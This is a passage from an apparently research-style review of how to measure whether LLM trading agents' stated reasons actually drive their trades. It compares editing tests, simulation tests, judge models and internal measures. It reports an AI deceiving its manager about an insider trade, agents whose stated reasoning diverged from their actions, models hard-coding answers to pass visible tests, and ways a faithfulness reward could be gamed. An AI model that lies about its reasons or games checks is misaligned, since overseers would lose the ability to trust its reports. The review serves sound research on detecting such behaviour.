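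In another case, an agent sold all its shares in response to false prices. The next day it reasoned as if it still held nine Apple shares, and did nothing. Its reasoning was wrong about its holdings, which is a grounding error, but could still be a true account of why it did nothing. Yan and colleagues recorded the agents' reasoning throughout, so someone could compare it with the trades, but their nine reported measures cover only returns, risk and position size.

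### Delayed trades and cited news

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran agents built on 21 models for 50 trading days in 2025, using live data from the American stock market and from Polymarket, where people bet on events. To find out whether the agents were guessing, they recalculated each agent's return as if it had held the portfolio it chose k days earlier:

Δₖ = return with a delay of k days − return without delay

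If an agent responds to current information, the delay should reduce its returns, making Δₖ negative. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced returns by about 2 per cent. On shares, a two-day delay increased returns by 0.03 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that delay systematically harms performance and that the agents depend on current signals, but the Polymarket results support this much better than the share results do.

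Another problem is that the formula, as printed, counts fewer days when the delay is longer. With k = 16, it covers 18 daily returns instead of 50. Suppose the habit model holds Harbour every day and the share rises 0.1 per cent a day. Its return is 5.1 per cent over 50 days and 1.8 per cent over 18, so Δ₁₆ is −3.3 points, even though the delay didn't change its holdings. The missing days don't explain the Polymarket result as easily, because 17 of the 21 agents lost money there and a shorter period would usually have reduced their losses.

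Even a perfect version of the test wouldn't identify the signal an agent trades on, because delay would also worsen the results of an agent that copied yesterday's price movements, whatever reasons it wrote.

Yu and colleagues examined those reasons separately, using another language model to label each day's reasoning by whether it mentioned the agent's holdings, past prices or news. News was the most common label in both markets. The labels describe what the agents wrote about, so the habit model would receive the news label every morning.

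One of their case studies shows why a record of live trading can't establish whether an agent's stated reasons drove its decisions. In late August 2025, large technology shares rallied, and the agents' average cash holding fell from 17 to 7.5 per cent within four trading days. GPT-4.1 attributed its purchases to strong earnings and favourable analysts, but rising prices alone might have led to the same purchases. Good news and rising prices usually occur together. An experimenter can separate their effects by changing the news and leaving the prices alone, as Yan and colleagues did.

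### Auditing the records

More detailed audits check whether an agent's reasons are accurate and complete. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same news and prices for ten Chinese shares and audited the 1,070 decision points at which the models traded. The auditors found at least one fault, or something they couldn't verify, at 73 per cent of these points. Most of the problems involved evidence, such as a distorted source or an important fact left out.

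Liu and colleagues listed the important facts, good and bad, without looking at the model's report or at later prices, and fixed the list before checking the report for omissions. This avoids a weakness in Trade-R1's check, which retrieves passages that resemble the model's own argument. An auditor using such a list would notice if the Harbour paragraph left out the detained ships.

Newer models don't necessarily avoid these faults. GPT-6 Sol made 96 trades with no errors in its orders or its account of its holdings, but 41 of those trades had evidence problems. Better grounding might also be associated with better trades, and this weaker claim would justify Trade-R1's reward. When Liu and colleagues removed every trade with an evidence problem from the histories of the 12 original models that traded, average returns rose by 8.86 percentage points. Removing equal numbers of purchases and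 sales at random raised returns by about 5.3 points, and chance could explain the difference. Risk-adjusted measures improved by more than chance would explain, which gives the claim some support.

An agent that discussed the bad news before buying Harbour could pass this audit and still be trading from habit. Some agents do not even follow their own analysis. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) reports a gap between what portfolio agents said and what they did, of 0.30 in simulations on past data and 0.23 in live trading with pretend money. The judge model's ratings of coherence also differed systematically from a mechanical comparison of the agents' signals with their trades, which is a reason for caution about the consistency rating in Trade-R1's score.

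Other parts of an agent can also make the final trade differ from the one its stated reasons support. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) found that agents' final decisions often differed from their provisional ones, while human participants mostly kept to their early views. Such a change isn't unfaithful when each stage adds information, but an early report may then explain the final trade poorly. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) describes rationales for holding closely linked shares, and a separate risk check that then reduced those holdings.

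In some settings, stated intentions predict trades. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put agents built on 14 models into simulated markets and counted the buying and selling words in their written plans. Agents whose plans leaned towards buying were significantly more likely to buy. Ouyang and Sui call the text a "primary, causal driver" of the trades, but their regression shows only that reasoning and decisions were consistent. It would give the same result if the model had already decided to buy and then expressed that choice in both the plan and the order.

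They also changed the agents' instructions, for example by encouraging them to chase rising prices, which changed both the agents' reasoning and the size of market bubbles. The instructions could have affected the orders directly as well as through the written plan. To test the plan's own effect, an experimenter would have to edit the plan and keep the instructions the same.

### Better arguments without better trades

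In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had several agents propose portfolios, criticise one another and revise. GPT-5 rated their arguments from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, consideration of alternatives and "causal alignment". Causal alignment consistently scored lowest, at 0.65 to 0.81.

For causal alignment, the judge rated whether an argument's claims about causes had the right kind of support. Causal faithfulness is whether the argument led to the agent's decision. "Harbour's shares rose after its last three grain contracts, so this one will push them up" would score badly on alignment because it treats a pattern as a cause, even if it was why the agent bought Harbour. A sound causal argument about revenue would score well even if the agent had ignored it.

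More elaborate prompts raised the average rating from 0.72 to 0.84 but didn't consistently raise returns. The prompts contained the same principles of causal reasoning that the judge used for scoring, so the agents in effect had the scoring criteria. Across 210 runs, the correlation between rating and return was 0.03. This is limited evidence against the rating, because nearly all the runs had similar ratings (standard deviation 0.023), and even a useful rating would predict returns poorly over so narrow a range.

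Two smaller findings bear more directly on the link between reasons and trades. Huang and colleagues found coherent reasoning but an inconsistent portfolio in ten of the 17 runs in one set, which combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5 mini. In one period of severe market stress, three different combinations of models produced the same portfolio, which divided the money equally. Huang and colleagues attribute this to agents giving in to one another too easily. The models may also have used an equal split as a default, with little influence from the arguments.

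In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade for a simulated firm. It acted on an inside tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. A false reason based on real market news would match the context well. An honest report would too, since the tip is also in the context, so rewarding similarity would do little to encourage honesty. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its behaviour doesn't show how often current models would do the same.

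### A test that would record all three

Each of these studies either changes the news or scores the agent's stated reasons, but none does both. A decisive test would do both and record the agent's pick, its stated reasons and the similarity score for every run.

The experimenter would start with a briefing from after the model's training cutoff, so that the model couldn't remember the outcome, and give it to the model 30 times. Suppose the model picks Harbour in 24 runs and usually names the grain contract as the decisive reason. The experimenter would then prepare two altered briefings and give the model each one 30 times. In one, the customer has cancelled the contract, but the wording, the prices and all the other items stay the same. In the other, the experimenter would make a similar-sized change to an irrelevant item, such as the location of Calder Bank's new office.

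If the model picks Harbour in 23 of 30 runs after the irrelevant change and in 6 of 30 after the cancellation, the contract's effect is (23 − 6)/30, or 0.57. The habit model would pick Harbour every time, so the contract's effect would be 0. The experimenter would score each rationale against the briefing that the model had read.

| Pick after the cancellation | Rationale | Likely score | What it suggests |
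|---|---|---|---|
| Another share | Cites the cancellation | High | The news mattered as stated |
| Another share | Leaves out the cancellation | High | An influence is missing from the rationale |
| Harbour | Cites the cheaper fuel instead | High | The contract was not needed for the pick |
| Harbour | Still cites a signed contract | Lower with a careful judge, perhaps high with embeddings | The rationale is ungrounded |

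To follow up on the third row, the experimenter would need to reverse both items together. A model that still bought Harbour would look much more like the habit model. To test whether the news affects the decision through the written reasoning, the experimenter would also restore the original briefing and replace the reasoning paragraph with an argument for Calder that doesn't name a pick.

Repeating this test over many briefings and models would show whether the score on the original briefing predicts the size of the effect. The comparison should be between transcripts that copy similar amounts of wording, for the reasons Frias's audit revealed. A developer could also run the test before and after training on the score. If the average score rises but the effect of the decisive news stays the same, the model has learned to write higher-scoring paragraphs for the trades it was already making.

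## Tests of the faithfulness measures themselves

Replacing a similarity score with another measure only helps if the replacement tracks faithfulness better, which researchers also have to test. The main alternatives are:

- editing tests, which change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes
- simulation tests, which check whether a second model can use the reasoning to predict the first model's answers to changed questions
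- judge models, which read the reasoning and rate its faithfulness
- internal measures, which use the model's probabilities or hidden activity as well as its text

### Editing the reasoning

Many editing tests follow Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Shen, Wang and colleagues describe the general procedure in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). A model writes reasoning C and gives an answer a. The experimenter edits C, makes the model answer again from the edited version, and gets a new answer a′. If a′ = a, the edited part apparently wasn't needed, which *FaithCoT-Bench* treats as a sign of possible unfaithfulness.

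Tests can cut the reasoning short ("early answering"), remove steps, add mistakes, or paraphrase it. For the stock model, an experimenter could insert "The grain contract has fallen through" into the paragraph about Harbour. The news model should then pick another share, while the habit model would still pick Harbour.

But an answer can also stay unchanged when the stated reasoning is faithful. Early answering might remove only a final check of something the model had already worked out. A model might ignore an inserted mistake because the briefing still reports a signed contract. Paraphrasing should change the answer only if it changes the meaning. Shen and colleagues say their paraphrases "may invert or distort" the meaning, so it isn't clear whether a faithful model's answer should change.

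These tests also measure only causal faithfulness, so a model that never mentioned the footer about the manager's shares could still pass.

### Comparing measures with human labels

Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods against human judgements of 1,183 chains of thought. Four models wrote the chains in answer to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language model reasoning separately labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed the cases they disagreed on or were unsure about and discarded any they couldn't settle.

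Most of the chains were labelled faithful, so a method could agree with the annotators most of the time by calling everything faithful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but used "faithful" as often as they actually did. If 80 of 100 chains are faithful and a method calls all 100 faithful, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, or 100 on the scale Shen and colleagues use.

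Correcting for chance agreement made a large difference for GPT-4o's chains on logic questions. The adding-mistakes test and a judge that read the whole chain each agreed with the annotators 82.7 per cent of the time, but their kappas were 29.6 and 58.8 respectively. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 75 per cent for the test and 58 per cent for the judge. It was higher for the test because the test flagged far fewer chains as unfaithful.

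The table gives kappa × 100 for the logic questions. The GPT-4o column is for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, according to the main text of *FaithCoT-Bench*.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole chain | 45.6 | 46.5 | 58.8 | 30.0 |
| Judge, step by step | 17.0 | 17.8 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 12.3 | 21.6 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrasing | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.0 | 4.4 |
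| Removing steps | −7.6 | −5.6 | 15.2 | −3.1 |
| Early answering | −10.7 | −14.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Random guessing | −15.3 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 2.1 |

Random guessing should score about 0 but scored −15.3 on Llama's chains, which shows how noisy these figures are. With about 100 questions per set, the gap between 33.8 for the step-by-step judge and 29.6 for adding mistakes is weak evidence of a real difference. The whole-chain judge's lead is more convincing because it appears with all four models. Results also varied by subject. On mathematics, adding mistakes scored 54.0 on Llama's chains but only 10.7 on Qwen's.

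None of the eleven methods in *FaithCoT-Bench* was an embedding score, so the paper doesn't show whether cosine similarity is better or worse than the alternatives. The method closest to an embedding score was perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording is, and it did no better than chance on the logic questions.

### Whether a reader can label a cause

The whole-chain judge may have done well because it had the same task as the annotators. Both had only the text, which they checked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and one-sided arguments, and the judge's prompt defined unfaithfulness much as the annotators' instructions did. The annotators couldn't have told the news model from the habit model by reading the text. An editing test provides evidence they didn't have, so when it disagrees with their label, the label may be wrong.

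The two annotators' final labels agreed closely, with kappas from 81.0 to 97.2. This shows they could apply the criteria consistently after discussion, but not that the criteria identify causes. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their signs match the model's internal reasoning.

One of their printed examples also raises doubts about the criteria. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It reasoned that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for anything, and correctly chose that option. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the chain contains no clear reversal.

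The annotators also labelled as unfaithful 52 per cent of the chains with wrong answers and 23 per cent of those with correct answers. Models may reason less faithfully when they get a question wrong, but the annotators may also have treated some errors as unfaithfulness, although they were instructed not to.

Judge models can miss faults in reasoning even when the text contains everything needed to find them. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on mathematical reasoning with errors inserted at known positions and steps deleted. The judges were much worse at locating an error than at detecting that one existed, and they consistently overrated the completeness of reasoning with missing steps. The best judge depended on the task. A judge like Trade-R1's could also overrate reasoning that omits steps.

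### Measuring how information reaches the answer

Jia and colleagues also quantify their three requirements for faithful reasoning: sufficiency, completeness and necessity. They measure sufficiency as H_q(A | C), a separate model q's uncertainty about the answer A when given only the reasoning C.

For the other two, they block the model's access to part of the text as it produces the answer, and measure how much its probabilities p change:

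Completeness: KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

Necessity: KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reasoning is complete, blocking the prompt should change the model's answer probabilities little, so KL-DE should be low. KL-Nec should be high if the reasoning is necessary, because blocking the reasoning should then change those probabilities a lot. Suppose the news model gives Harbour a probability of 0.95 when it can use its paragraph and 0.5 when it can't. Its KL-Nec is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. The habit model gives Harbour 0.95 either way, so its KL-Nec is 0.

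A second pair of measures uses gradients. For each token t, the gradient size g_t is how strongly the model's loss on the answer would respond to a tiny change in that token's embedding. Grad-DE is the share of the total that belongs to the prompt, and Grad-Nec is the share that belongs to the reasoning:

Grad-DE = Σ_P g_t / Σ_all g_t

Grad-Nec = Σ_C g_t / Σ_all g_t

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on science questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3 per cent. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. KL-Nec wrongly gave the DeepSeek model the higher score, and Jia and colleagues consider it unreliable on its own.

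KL-Nec may have failed because it measures whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer, while the check tested whether the reasoning is honest about the hint. Suppose the hint is a professor's suggestion, and the model truthfully writes that it is following it. If an experimenter blocks the reasoning, the model can still find the suggestion in the prompt and give the same answer, so KL-Nec would be low even though the reasoning was honest.

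They found a separate problem with KL-DE. When a model's answers are almost fixed, KL-DE depends heavily on how certain the model is. A stock model with a strong habit would give such answers.

The successful results are also limited evidence, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Gradient shares also depend on length. If every token had an equal gradient, a 500-token paragraph after a 30,000-token briefing would get 1.6 per cent of the total, so a developer couldn't compare that figure with one from a short quiz question.

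Jia and colleagues also used these ideas to change how models learn, without scoring the content of the reasoning. In one method, only the reasoning tokens directly contribute to weight updates. A model trained this way on hint-free mathematics problems still followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained one. But its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint in about 90 per cent of those cases, whereas that rate fell during normal training. In a programming task, models trained with this method still cheated by hard-coding the answers to visible tests, but the cheating was visible in their reasoning much more often.

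### Similarity inside the model

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at a given point in a text. Researchers can take the cosine between two hidden states, as they can with embeddings. Hidden states come from the model that made the pick rather than a separate encoder, so the news model and the habit model could have different hidden states even when their paragraphs are identical. Comparing hidden states avoids the basic objection to text similarity. But a high cosine still shows only that two states are alike, and what they share may have had no effect on the answer.

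Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured both similarity and effect. They ran five open models twice on each question, once answering directly and once after reasoning. At the point where the model gave its answer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers calculated the cosine between the two lists. They then removed the features active in both runs from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer:

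Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost none. But the cosine hardly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with an above-median cosine, 54 per cent had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of a cause even when it is computed from the model's own activity instead of the two texts.

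Δp also has a problem as a measure of faithfulness, because the researchers included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The habit model would meet this condition every morning. Features that respond to Harbour's name would probably be active in both runs, and removing them would probably stop the model from picking Harbour, so it would get a high Δp even though its paragraph had nothing to do with the pick. A model that needed its reasoning to reach the answer would often answer differently without it, and those cases would be excluded. Δp also depends on which layer is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

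### Detecting unfaithfulness from hidden states

VERITAS, a different internal method, trains a detector on labelled examples. To build it, Wang, He and colleagues (2026, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*) paired faithful and unfaithful chains about the same question and calculated the average difference between their hidden states. They used the Jacobian lens, which links hidden states to words, to find words associated with the faithful side, such as "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier uses how closely a new chain's hidden states match these words, at different layers and stages of the reasoning, to predict whether the chain is faithful.

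The researchers tested VERITAS on the labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* and on BonaFide, a set of chains of thought that followed a misleading hint, labelled by whether they acknowledged it. BonaFide's labels are more reliable because an experimenter inserted the hint. Using hidden states from Qwen3-4B, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.852 on BonaFide, 0.765 on *FaithCoT-Bench*'s mathematics questions and 0.641 on its biology questions, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported whichever combination of features scored highest.

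However, the hidden states didn't usually come from the model that had written the chain. Wang and colleagues fed the finished chains to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's hidden states, which would be identical for the news model's and the habit model's transcripts. VERITAS as tested is therefore closer to a trained judge than to a direct observation of the decision. A developer could apply it to the deciding model's own hidden states, but would still need labels that reflect what caused its decisions.

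Its advantage over judge models also needs a harder test. The judges had seven or eight billion parameters and scored only 0.581 and 0.425 on BonaFide. A capable reader should do much better, because the text shows whether a chain acknowledges its hint.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Simulation tests don't need human labels, because researchers can check each prediction against what the model does. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use such a test to train models. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion about the answer, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning passes if the prediction matches the answer the first model gives without the cue.

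When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to say outright that the cue influenced the answer. Hase and Potts keep the rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly. Training makes the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and argued the matter was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically consider it unacceptable, but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model did give the opposite answer when the user's opinion was removed.

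On a set of logical inference questions, training raised the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Hase and Potts combine both kinds of accuracy in the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that called every answer influenced would get a G-mean of 0, because it would never identify an answer as uninfluenced. Training improved the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. It also improved results on cues and question sets that the model hadn't trained on.

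But the improvement didn't extend to every kind of influence. On cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53 to 57 per cent. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", but this improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to general changes, or vice versa, so a stock model trained to admit following a user's opinion might still not mention its Harbour habit.

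### Whether this reward can be gamed

This reward would be harder to game than a similarity score. Copying the briefing would add little, since the simulator already has the question, and better writing can't change the answer the simulator has to predict. An honest admission such as "I pick Harbour on most days whatever the news" would lower a similarity score, but it would help the simulator predict what the habit model does when the news changes.

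A model can earn the reward without explaining anything by becoming more predictable. A model that always bought Harbour would be easy to simulate whatever it wrote. Hase and Potts guard against this by comparing the simulator with one that sees only the answer, and they found that some gains didn't come from the reasoning. To keep the model's behaviour stable, they also include some of its answers to the changed questions in the training data.

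A model could also write "Without your opinion, I would say yes", which gives the simulator enough information to predict the answer but doesn't tell the reader why the opinion mattered. The rewritten chains are post hoc, like Trading-R1's reconstructed arguments, although Hase and Potts check them against the model's behaviour. The training may teach a model to attach a standard admission to familiar cues.

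In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of training as one way to make a model's descriptions of itself consistent with its behaviour. They warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure trivially, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest also training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

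### How far the measures agree

The measures need different kinds of access, and each misses something different.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tests | Runs of the model on edited reasoning | Whether the answer depends on the text | Influences that the text leaves out |
| Simulation tests | Runs on changed inputs, and a simulator | Whether the reasoning predicts the response to those changes | Influences that nobody thought to change |
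| Judge models | The transcript | Gaps, contradictions and invented claims | A good paragraph written for a settled pick |
| Internal measures | The model's probabilities, gradients or hidden states | Which text or internal features affected the answer | Whether the words describe those effects accurately |

Some disagreement between the measures is reasonable. In the footer example, the model should pass an editing test and fail a simulation test that removes the footer, because the two tests measure different senses of faithfulness.

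Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. Young cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures gave different results on the same data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how much the choice of classifier changes the conclusion on the same data. Even the ranking of methods can change. Shen and colleagues found that judges matched the study's labels on logic questions much better than early answering did. When the VERITAS researchers used the same labels with smaller judges and ran early answering on Qwen3-4B, early answering did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.695 compared with 0.606 for the judge.

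Labels based on reading can't settle these disagreements, but testing the measures on models with known habits could help. A developer could train one model to pick Harbour whenever a briefing mentions it and another to choose from the news, then confirm the difference by reversing the news. The developer would collect paragraphs from both models that support the same pick equally well, and check which measures can be used to tell the models apart. The developer could test embedding scores the same way, matching the amount of copied wording as in Frias's audit.
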